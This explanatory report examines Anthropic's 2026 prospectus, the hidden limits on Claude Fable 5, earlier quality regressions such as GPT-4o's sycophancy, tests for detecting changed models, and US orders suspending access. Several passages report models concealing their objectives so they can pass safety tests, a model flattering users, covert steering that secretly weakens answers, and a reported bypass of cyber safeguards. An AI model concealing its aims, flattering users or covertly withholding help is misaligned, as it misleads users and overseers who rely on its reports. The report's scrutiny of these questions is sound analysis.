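Two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), based on Reuters' reporting of a draft prospectus, repeated investors' guess that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Both are programming tools that also offer rivals' models, so either could quickly move work away from Claude. Many other contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

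Anthropic has far less freedom with its own suppliers. It has promised at least $389.9 billion to four companies that also sell AI models or are developing them: Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. It must pay much of this no matter how little its customers use. According to the draft prospectus, Anthropic could not cancel 80% of its spending commitments, which then totaled $518 billion.

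This is good evidence for the reply that developers are dependent too. A cloud company could put more pressure on Anthropic than Anthropic could put on a customer with a simple application and a tested alternative. But Anthropic's dependence doesn't help its customers, and a dispute with a supplier could interrupt their service. Customers also haven't made much use of their freedom to switch. Huxiu put Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, which means that the customers it had a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much.

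Anthropic's costs are fixed but its customers are free to leave, which also gives it a reason to make leaving harder. Kahn reported that it increasingly offers businesses lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts that have a minimum spend and can't be cancelled. These contracts make it more expensive for a business to switch suppliers.

### What it revealed about safety

Anthropic warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). The more specific warnings are more useful to someone judging its safety work:

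- Its models write a large and growing share of its code and do some of its safety research. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could undermine that research or introduce flaws into later models.
- Its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment may decline.
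- The insurance industry as a whole may not be able to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

The first warning also concerns reliability, because a flaw introduced during internal work could reach customers in a later model. The second weakens the evidence in every system card, because a model that hides its objectives could pass the tests the card describes. Anthropic also warned investors about the effects of government orders. It said its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled, and could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection.

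Mowshowitz read the same document less favourably. He thought Anthropic had mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem and played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Both readings are possible because lawyers put warnings in a prospectus to protect the company, while bankers want it to attract investors.

The most important safety disclosure came in an amendment on 10 November, nine days before trading began. Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold requires that the pace of capability improvement double, that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and that the trend seem likely to accelerate further. The policy applies if Anthropic either observes the doubling or expects it, and the company based its determination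 on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive versions of the passage:

| Date | Recognising an acceleration in time | The threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Anthropic might fail to | No current model designated as exceeding it |
| 2 November | It had failed to in the past | It might "imminently" meet it |
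| 10 November | It had failed to in the past | It had met it |

Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, reported that this model did not seem to have met the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. The card and the amendment are compatible, because the card was about one model and the amendment was about the company's future research. But Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Its forecasts are also missing from the public version of an assessment by METR, a nonprofit evaluator.

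### What liability adds

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does not certify that a prospectus is true. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice on its cover that no regulator has judged its accuracy. The pressure on companies to be accurate comes largely from the threat of lawsuits.

Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, misstated an important fact or left out a fact needed to keep it from misleading. They don't have to prove the company intended to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sold the shares are also liable unless they can show they investigated with reasonable care, so people outside the safety team have a financial reason to question a claim before it is published. Damages are based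 on how much value the shares lost. If a buyer paid $83 and sold at $70 after the truth came out, the claim could be up to $13 a share, or $12.7 billion if it applied to every share in the offering.

This liability encourages corrections like the one on 2 November, when Anthropic replaced a warning that it might miss an acceleration with an admission that it had missed one. US courts have found companies' warnings misleading when they described something as a possibility after it had already happened. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic made the change for fear of a lawsuit, since the SEC's staff also comment on drafts.

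Liability is weaker for forecasts and opinions. A company that sincerely expects faster progress and is wrong has not necessarily misled anyone. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an honest opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for that opinion. An investor might use that argument against the determination of 10 November, but would first have to show that the missing forecasts mattered.

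The legal test also depends on whether a reasonable investor would consider a fact important, not on whether it matters to the public. Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice to one patient in 100,000. If the developer expected to pay little compensation, the flaw might matter little to shareholders but a great deal to patients. At a company as large as Google, even an expensive AI problem may be small beside total profits. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) therefore proposed a second prospectus, addressed to the public.

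Patients and other outsiders can't use Section 11, because they bought no shares. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must also weigh the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty.

Even shareholders have little say in how Anthropic is run. A company set up by Anthropic's seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect and remove a majority of the board, though Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. This arrangement may protect costly safety decisions from impatient investors, but outside shareholders who dislike the founders' decisions can do little except sell their shares.

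### Does wealth pay for safety?

Capital can pay for safety work that a poorer developer would skip. Anthropic's plans for research above its new threshold include recording all critical development activity, using AI to look for security threats and testing models systematically for misalignment, all of which need computing power and skilled staff. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, and the company is putting 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund.

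The pledges are promises to give to charity in general, and their value rises and falls with the share price. Safety organisations that come to rely on gifts of Anthropic shares would have a financial interest in the company's success, which could make them less willing to criticise it. A developer's safety budget doesn't help outsiders check the results unless some of the money pays for their access.

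### What a crash could do

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warned in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Wheeler, 2026) that an AI bust like those of the railways could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. On this view, the volatility of the shares does not resolve the worry about wealth, even though markets can take that wealth away.

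American railways went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, and at the peak of the first, construction took nearly 5% of the country's annual output, according to Fortune (2026). Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* describes how financiers such as J.P. Morgan reorganised bankrupt lines after the Panic of 1873, and how seven groups controlled two-thirds of the track by the early 1900s.

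Anthropic's contracts show how something similar could happen in AI. If businesses cut their spending, its revenue could fall within weeks while most of its computing bills remained. It could live on its cash for a time, but would eventually need new investors, easier terms or a buyer. Its cloud suppliers would be the obvious buyers, because they have profits from other businesses and know its operations well. Competition authorities might find it harder to object to such a purchase, since US merger policy makes an exception for a company that would otherwise fail and has no buyer that would harm competition less.

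The comparison with railways has limits. Track lasts for decades, whereas AI chips lose much of their value in a few years, so a buyer would gain a less lasting advantage. A crash could also make computing power and researchers cheaper for newcomers, and anyone with a copy of an open-weight model could keep using it after its developer failed. Princeton CITP thought open models might be the useful thing left after a bust, if regulation supported them. But the developers able to wait for prices to recover would mostly be those with other profitable businesses, such as Google and Meta. Falling valuations could therefore leave customers with fewer independent suppliers.

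## Changes to model quality that customers were not told about

A developer can change a hosted model at any time, and customers may not notice if its answers get worse. Anthropic deliberately made Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, give weaker help with one kind of work, building frontier AI, without telling the user. Customers learned of this only because Anthropic disclosed it in the model's system card. The case tests the premise that outsiders cannot check whether a model's quality has declined.

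### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 has the same weights (trained parameters) as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners. To make Fable 5 safe for general sale, Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI systems that look for risky requests. When a user of the Claude app asked about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (training one model on another's answers), the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice.

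One paragraph of the 319-page card described a different treatment for requests about frontier AI development, such as building training infrastructure or designing AI chips. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*, quoted it before Anthropic replaced it. These safeguards would "not be visible to the user", and Fable would go on answering, but less effectively. The card gave three examples of how:

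- **Prompt modification** changes the user's instructions before the model receives them.
- **Steering vectors** push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it works.
- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** changes the model's behaviour by training a small number of weights.

Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) reports that early prototypes of these safeguards caused repeated reasoning failures, and that the model showed apparent distress as a result. Anthropic found no such increase in distress with the version it launched.

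Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. This implies that a few customers would have been affected much more than the average across all customers suggests. If the affected organisations sent an average amount of traffic, about 30% of their requests would have received weakened answers. AI researchers are probably heavy users, which would make the true share lower.

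### Why Anthropic limited the model and hid it

Anthropic's main stated reason was safety. It worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this risk was. It also pointed out that its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and the safeguards would enforce that ban against those most willing to break it.

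After the backlash, a spokesperson gave a third reason, which was that the safeguards also kept foreign adversaries from using Claude to erode the American lead in chips and the software that runs them (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). The revised system card labels the original limits "competitive use safeguards" in one heading. These motives can all be sincere, but a rule that slows reckless rivals also slows careful ones, so outsiders can't tell from the rule how much of it is about safety.

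Anthropic explained why it hid the limits in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. It said users can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until the notice disappears, so the developer has to block a wide range of requests related to the forbidden topic, including many harmless ones. A hidden safeguard gives an attacker no such feedback, so it can be narrower, and Anthropic could release the model sooner.

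Visible safeguards did measurably lower performance. In Anthropic's own run of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, 20.9% of Fable's attempts triggered a safety refusal and Opus 4.8 finished them. Fable scored 84.3%, against 88% for Mythos 5. But hidden limits cause a harm that Anthropic's traffic estimate leaves out. Anyone who gets a poor answer about machine learning has to wonder whether the model is bad at the task or a hidden limit weakened the answer, including the many users whose requests never triggered the safeguard.

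### The backlash and the reversal

Criticism began within hours of the release. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) collected objections from open-source researchers who had long disliked Anthropic's closed approach and from people who usually sided with the company on safety.

Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, objected mainly to the concealment. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted that Anthropic was entitled to openly limit help with cybersecurity and biology, but asked why it did not use the same kind of classifier for AI research. He said he could no longer trust the best available model for his own work, and argued that research outside the large developers helps keep AI safe.

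Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the hidden degradation "shockingly hostile", according to *Behold Mythos!* (2026), an article from DeepLearning.AI. He also warned that it strengthened the argument that developers use safety as an excuse for monopolistic behaviour.

Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, criticized the safety reasoning. If the aim is to slow down AI that improves AI, Howard argued, the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier research and let everyone else have it, so that the frontier stands still while others catch up. Anthropic had done the reverse, which would advance the frontier and widen its lead. Howard's proposal could also advance the frontier, because a rival could use the best model to build a better one. But his point about power holds whether or not the proposal would work, because Anthropic had kept the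 tool for its own researchers while weakening it for researchers elsewhere.

On 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguards visible. It said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. In the app, flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice to the user. On the API, Fable would refuse them and return a reason. Anthropic published a revised system card on 11 June and warned that making the safeguards visible might lead to more false alarms, which its original design had tried to avoid.

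The reversal ended the concealment but kept the restriction, and Anthropic changed the safeguards again around the model's later suspension. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. *Behold Mythos!* compared the restriction to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to build programs that compete with its own. Anthropic replied to such complaints that bans on building competing models are standard across the industry. That is a weak defence against the charge of market power, because customers can't escape the ban by switching if every leading developer imposes it.

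### A supplier that competes with its customers

Anthropic sells Claude to companies and researchers who build their own models. The Fable case shows that a developer can lower the quality of what it sells to such customers without changing the product's name, its price or how its answers look. Fable cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, so affected customers would have paid double for answers that might have been no better than Opus 4.8's. The same methods would work on any other topic. A developer that started selling legal software could make its model less helpful to rival legal software firms, which might attribute the poor results to the difficulty of the law.

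More reassuringly, Anthropic promised to end the practice after about a day. It had described the practice in a public document, readers found the paragraph within hours, and customers with no formal power over the company made it change course. This is evidence that system cards can do some good even when the developer writes them, and that bad publicity can change a supplier's behavior faster than customers can leave. Anthropic may have been unusually sensitive to bad publicity because it had filed confidentially for its stock market listing just over a week earlier.

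Both readings are right, but the second depends on Anthropic's decision to disclose. People learned of the limits from the card, and there is no sign that anyone had detected them from Fable's answers. A developer that said nothing might have kept such limits in place for months. The complaints also came from researchers who had large audiences and enough expertise to understand the paragraph immediately. A small firm that suspected its answers were being weakened would have had no such audience and no proof.

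The public record has also become harder to follow. The revised card no longer contains the original paragraph. Its list of changes states that Anthropic updated the safeguards and their description, but doesn't mention that the original safeguards were hidden from users. The full wording survives because critics copied it. Two days after the release, Quiroz-Gutierrez described the original limit as a switch to a less capable model, although the card had said Fable would not fall back to one.

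### Three earlier cases

In three earlier cases a popular product got worse without any intention to harm customers. The table relies on the companies' own accounts.

| | GPT-4o update | Three Claude bugs | Claude Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed first | Some of OpenAI's testers, before launch | Users | Users |
| How long it lasted | About five days, 24–29 April 2025 | About six weeks, from 5 August 2025 | Nearly seven weeks, 4 March–20 April 2026 |
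| Share affected | Not stated | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Not stated |
| Disclosed when it began | No | No | One change of three |
| Disclosed later | Two explanations within days | Incident notices, then a technical report on 17 September | A report on 23 April |

The first case involved sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and didn't announce the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. The updated model began to validate people's doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt the model was "slightly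 off", but OpenAI launched it anyway because its standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, though not all of them would have used the updated model. The case also shows a weakness in relying on customers to punish bad suppliers, because many people like flattery and customers won't punish a fault they like.

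Anthropic's 2025 bugs were harder to recognise. The largest sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and a third sometimes made the model discard the most probable next word. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* says that users began complaining in early August, but the company didn't start investigating until late that month because the first complaints looked like normal variation in feedback. Its own tests missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also prevented engineers from reading most of the faulty conversations.

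The headline percentages understate what some customers experienced. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, and later messages in the same conversation tended to go there too. The problem was rarer for customers who bought the model through a cloud company. Misrouted traffic peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Customers could have got better answers by buying the same model from another seller if they had known about the problem. Anthropic told them only in September, in *Model output quality* (2025), a series of notices on its public status page.

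The Claude Code complaints of 2026 came from three changes to the tool. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did to shorten users' waits. A second change had a bug that made the model repeatedly forget why it had taken earlier steps. The third change was an instruction to write shorter answers, which lowered the score on one of Anthropic's tests by 3%. Goldman describes the changes as quiet, but Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that a message inside the product had explained the first one. Most users kept the lower default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see, which could mean that they accepted less reasoning in exchange for shorter waits or that they never looked at the setting.

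InfoQ (2026) reported that Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user, analysed 6,852 of the tool's session files, containing 234,760 actions that the model had taken through other software. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Anthropic's report described similar symptoms but didn't confirm everything in her analysis. Few customers keep that many records or have the skill to analyse them.

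That report also assured customers, "We never intentionally degrade our models." Less than seven weeks later, Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards designed to make some answers worse. Customers who had read the assurance in April could reasonably have expected a warning, although Anthropic could reply that it took nothing away because the model had never offered full help on the affected topics.

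### Repeated benchmark runs

The simplest way to check for an undisclosed drop in quality is to give the model the same tasks every week and compare the scores. This would catch a large drop on ordinary work, but small drops are difficult to separate from chance. If a model's true accuracy fell from 80% to 77%, a customer who drew new questions for each run would need about 2,900 questions per run to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall by the usual statistical standard. Reusing the same questions reduces the noise, but the model's answers still vary from one attempt to the next.

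The customer also has to test the product they use. The Claude Code changes didn't affect Anthropic's API, so someone who ran a benchmark through the API would have seen nothing wrong. Repeated runs could have revealed Fable's hidden limits only if the questions included some about frontier AI development. Even after a clear fall in the score, the customer wouldn't know whether the developer had swapped the model, changed its instructions or introduced a bug.

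### Statistical tests on outputs

A more sensitive method ignores whether answers are right and compares the pattern of the text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed one in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The customer asks a trusted copy of the model and the hosted service the same questions several times each, then calculates how similar the answers are:

difference = similarity within the first set + similarity within the second set − 2 × similarity between the sets

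If both sets come from the same model, answers should be about as similar across the sets as within them, and the result will be close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.5 within each set but 0.4 between them, the result is 0.2. The customer then works out how often chance alone would produce a result that large.

The best test in the 2024 study typically detected 77% of the altered models, using an average of ten answers per question. The researchers then tried it on commercial services offering four of Meta's open-weight Llama models. Of 31 services, 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published. Those models are now old, but the method can also be applied to newer ones.

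This test depends on having a trusted copy of the model. Anyone can download Llama, but customers of Claude or GPT can only compare today's answers with ones they saved earlier. That can show that something has changed since then, but not whether the original model was the one the developer advertised. Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 and fewer safeguards, might have served as a reference, but only vetted partners could use it. The test also doesn't show whether a change made the model worse. A harmless adjustment to save computing power can alter the pattern of answers, and the test will miss a limit on one topic if none of the questions cover it.

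### Cryptographic proofs

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) calls judging a model by its output alone unreliable and proposes a mathematical guarantee instead. It works in three steps:

1. The provider commits to a model, in effect by publishing a fingerprint of its weights that it can't later match to different ones.
2. For each answer, the provider produces a proof that the committed model generated it.
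3. The customer checks the proof, which doesn't reveal the weights.

This type of proof is called a zkSNARK. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) described such methods as infeasible for large models. Anthropic's open-source prototype, FlashProve, followed in November, but its overhead is 70 to 95 times, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). If cost rose in proportion, proving an answer that costs one cent to generate would cost around 70 to 95 cents. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues are among those working on cheaper alternatives (*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, 2026).

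Spot checks could make proofs practical even when each one takes a lot of computation. If the provider had to prove one answer in every thousand, and couldn't predict which, the overhead would be about 7% to 10%. A customer who checked 100 random answers would almost certainly catch a provider that replaced the model for a tenth of its answers, but would have only a 3% chance of catching a change that affected 0.03% of them.

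Anthropic emphasises the threat from someone between the developer and the customer, such as a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model or an attacker who tampers with the answers. Proofs are well suited to detecting this. They would also help with an update like GPT-4o's, because customers would learn that a different model was answering, though not that it had become sycophantic.

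These proofs help less when a developer changes what goes into the model. All three Claude Code changes could have passed a proof that covered only the weights, because the same models were receiving different settings, histories or instructions. In the case of Fable's hidden limits, extra fine-tuning would break the match with the committed weights, but a modified prompt would not, unless the proof also covered the exact text the model received. The customer would then need to see that text, and developers often keep their instructions to a model secret.

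A proof also can't establish that the committed model is safe, but it could connect the model to someone else's evidence. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an event page from the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that an auditor or user could check whether the model in service is the one outside evaluators tested or a modified version to which their results no longer apply. The page also describes a hardware approach that uses the confidential computing features of modern processors. These features can confirm which software a chip is running, but the customer must trust the chip's manufacturer.

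## Government orders that cut off access to Claude in 2026

The US government twice ordered people to stop using Anthropic's models in 2026. In February and March, it told federal agencies and military contractors to drop Claude during a dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons. In June, it barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. An AI developer's customers can therefore lose access to a model even when the developer wants to keep selling it to them.

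### Three weeks without Fable 5

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm Eastern time | Anthropic receives the order, then disables both models for all customers |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide on Anthropic's own services, and cloud companies follow |

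Three days after it went on sale, Fable 5 became unavailable for almost three weeks. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working throughout.

The order covered every foreign national, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but not their nationality. Many requests also reach Claude through other companies' software. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for businesses from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned that the rules could apply to those requests if they came from a foreign employee.

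*Total Recall*, a note from the business research firm Forrester, points out that Anthropic could have kept serving Americans if it had already had a way to screen out everyone else. Anthropic would have needed to collect citizenship details from subscribers and from the staff of every corporate customer. Such checks would make a future order less disruptive for Americans, but perhaps also more likely, because the government could cut off foreigners without angering American businesses.

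### The legal basis and the missing documents

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. But the government did not publish the order, its reasons or the law it relied on. Anthropic's public statements describe the letter without reproducing it.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis for the directive. The act lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department has regularly used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but applying one to every non-American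 was unprecedented. The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls against a particular frontier model.

The letter was private, so customers could not tell what Anthropic had to do to restore access to the models, or whether the same reasoning would apply to another developer's model.

### The dispute over Fable's safeguards

The government acted after researchers at Amazon reported a way around some of the safeguards that stop Fable from helping with cyberattacks. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said the report raised serious national security concerns and that Anthropic was responsible for fixing the flaw (Willing, *Anthropic's Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*, 2026). He also said that the White House had first asked Anthropic's chief executive,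 Dario Amodei, to fix or withdraw Fable, and that Amodei had declined (SiliconANGLE, *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*, 2026).

Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that if a finding like this justified a recall, no developer could release a new model, since nobody knows how to make safeguards impossible to bypass. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could match the most serious result in Amazon's report.

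In *Who pulls the plug* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya found this defence awkward because Anthropic had presented the underlying Mythos model as exceptionally dangerous and then said that a bypass of Fable's safeguards gave attackers nothing new. Both claims can be true if the bypass reached only harmless abilities, as Anthropic maintains, but an outsider would need Amazon's report to judge whether it did.

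Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, a supplier to it and a rival. It had reasons to want Fable to succeed, because it sold the model through its own cloud service and lost it along with everyone else. Even so, Anthropic depends on Amazon, and Amazon's findings helped take Anthropic's best product off the market.

### How dependent the customers were

Most customers had a close substitute in Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) considered comparable to Fable. The same commentary argues that Europe's short-term loss was limited because most work there did not need the strongest model. Cyberdefence was an exception, since Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after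 Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, among the organisations that lost access, but also says ENISA was still negotiating for access days earlier.

Switching caused little disruption because few companies had built anything on Fable. Forrester thought most were still testing it and probably suffered no substantial harm from the suspension. Companies whose software automatically adopts the newest model were more exposed. Greenberg Traurig advised firms to check their promises to customers, data-handling rules, validation procedures and any industry regulations before sending work to another model. The investment firm a16z found that 81% of large companies used three or more model families, according to DesignRush's *Fable 5 Shutdown Exposes Every Agency's AI Blind Spot*. Contracts with several suppliers make switching easier, but the figure doesn't show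 how many companies had tested one model as a replacement for another.

*The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026), from the trade site The State of AI, reports that sessions already running on services such as GitHub Copilot began to fail, while new requests quietly fell back to a substitute. A programmer who had missed the news could have mistaken the substitute's answers for Fable's.

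Anthropic normally announces a model's retirement in advance, but this time customers had no warning. Their contracts were unlikely to help, because most agreements with AI providers let the provider suspend service to comply with the law, as Mishcon de Reya noted. A government could also forbid a supplier from warning its customers.

British politicians described heavier losses. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, said dozens of hospitals and companies had lost access during vital research. Another MP, Alistair Carns, said hospitals had been piloting the model. A three-day-old pilot is unlikely to have replaced anything a hospital relied on, but researchers could have lost work in progress.

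The order did little harm, mainly because it came early and named only two models. An order covering all of Anthropic's models would have stopped products that companies had spent years building, and customers would have needed a rival's model or an open-weight one. Export controls may be harder to apply to an older model with ordinary abilities, but there was no published rule customers could use to find the limit.

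### The model that came back

When customers regained access in July, the product included a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic said the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

*Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports complaints that the restored model blocked basic biology questions and was more restrictive about coding. Anthropic promised to reduce the false alarms over the following weeks. The new limits were visible, unlike the hidden ones at Fable's launch, so a programmer who ran into them could reword the request or try a competitor. The complaints don't show how often the restored model blocked legitimate work.

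Subscribers also objected to the price. Under limits set by Anthropic rather than the government, they could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable until 7 July and would then have to buy credits. After complaints, Anthropic extended the included access to 12 July.

Anthropic also promised the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and significant computing power for government research. Officials will therefore know more about future models, but customers will benefit only if officials publish what they find or insist on changes.

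### The preview of GPT-5.6

The US government also sought to limit OpenAI's next release. On 25 June, Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that two White House offices had asked the company to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. OpenAI began a limited preview the next day. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that the company sent the government the names of proposed customers and officials gave feedback.

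OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. After tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the company scheduled the general release for 9 July.

Officially, OpenAI could have refused the request. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a White House official denying that the company needed permission, since an executive order of 2 June rules out mandatory licences for AI models. But refusing would have been risky, because the request came less than two weeks after another department forced OpenAI's main rival to withdraw its best models. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the emerging system "a backdoor licensing regime". Critics of the system worry that, without published criteria or a right of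 appeal, officials could favour some companies over others.

Some observers suspected that the administration issued the June order to punish Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon. A source told Axios that the government stepped in over GPT-5.6 because its abilities resembled those of Mythos, which suggests that officials were worried about capability whoever the developer was. But the government sent OpenAI a request before its launch and sent Anthropic an order three days after, so punishment may still have been a motive.

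The preview shows a limit of using two suppliers as insurance. For several days at the end of June, the newest models from both Anthropic and OpenAI were available only to organisations that the US government had accepted. A customer of both companies was protected if either one failed, but not against a government decision that bound both. Nobody lost a working product to the preview, because GPT-5.5 stayed on sale.

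### Europe's response

Anthropic could not restore European governments' access, and even close allies had no agreed procedure for getting an exemption. The Next Web reported that the European Commission raised the matter with the White House and that British officials who asked for an exemption were told there was "zero chance". A Commission spokesman said that such measures should not discriminate against partners.

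Politicians from several parties and countries called for European alternatives, and many named the French developer Mistral, whose models lag behind the American ones. The European AI Forum, an industry association, demanded a summit on technological sovereignty. According to The Decoder, some researchers wanted a large joint investment in European models, while others thought Europe could not catch up and should secure access through contracts and trade policy.

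The European Commission published the EU's main plan on 3 June, before the suspension. The package covers chips, cloud computing, AI and open-source software, with a target of €422 billion in investment over ten years. It aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Commission had not yet decided how to pay for it. Only about 10% of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European sovereignty standard. The competition economist Cristina Caffarra called the package "very feeble".

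France's domestic intelligence service announced in June that it would replace the American company Palantir with a French firm, ChapsVision, for processing large amounts of data, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The switch involved data software rather than a frontier model. It was announced within days of the suspension, and a change of that size usually takes longer to plan.

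Forrester advised companies against simply moving to a non-American developer, since European and Chinese models are subject to their own governments' controls. It recommended software that can send work to several suppliers, replacements companies have already tested, and models they can run locally. AI Frontiers suggested that Europe could also make a cut-off more damaging for Washington, because American developers need European revenue and Dutch chipmaking machines. Europe could use this leverage sooner than it could build a competitive model, but it did not protect Europe from the cut-off in June.

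### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. Its agreements with Anthropic had always banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated.

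According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree on 24 February. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February.

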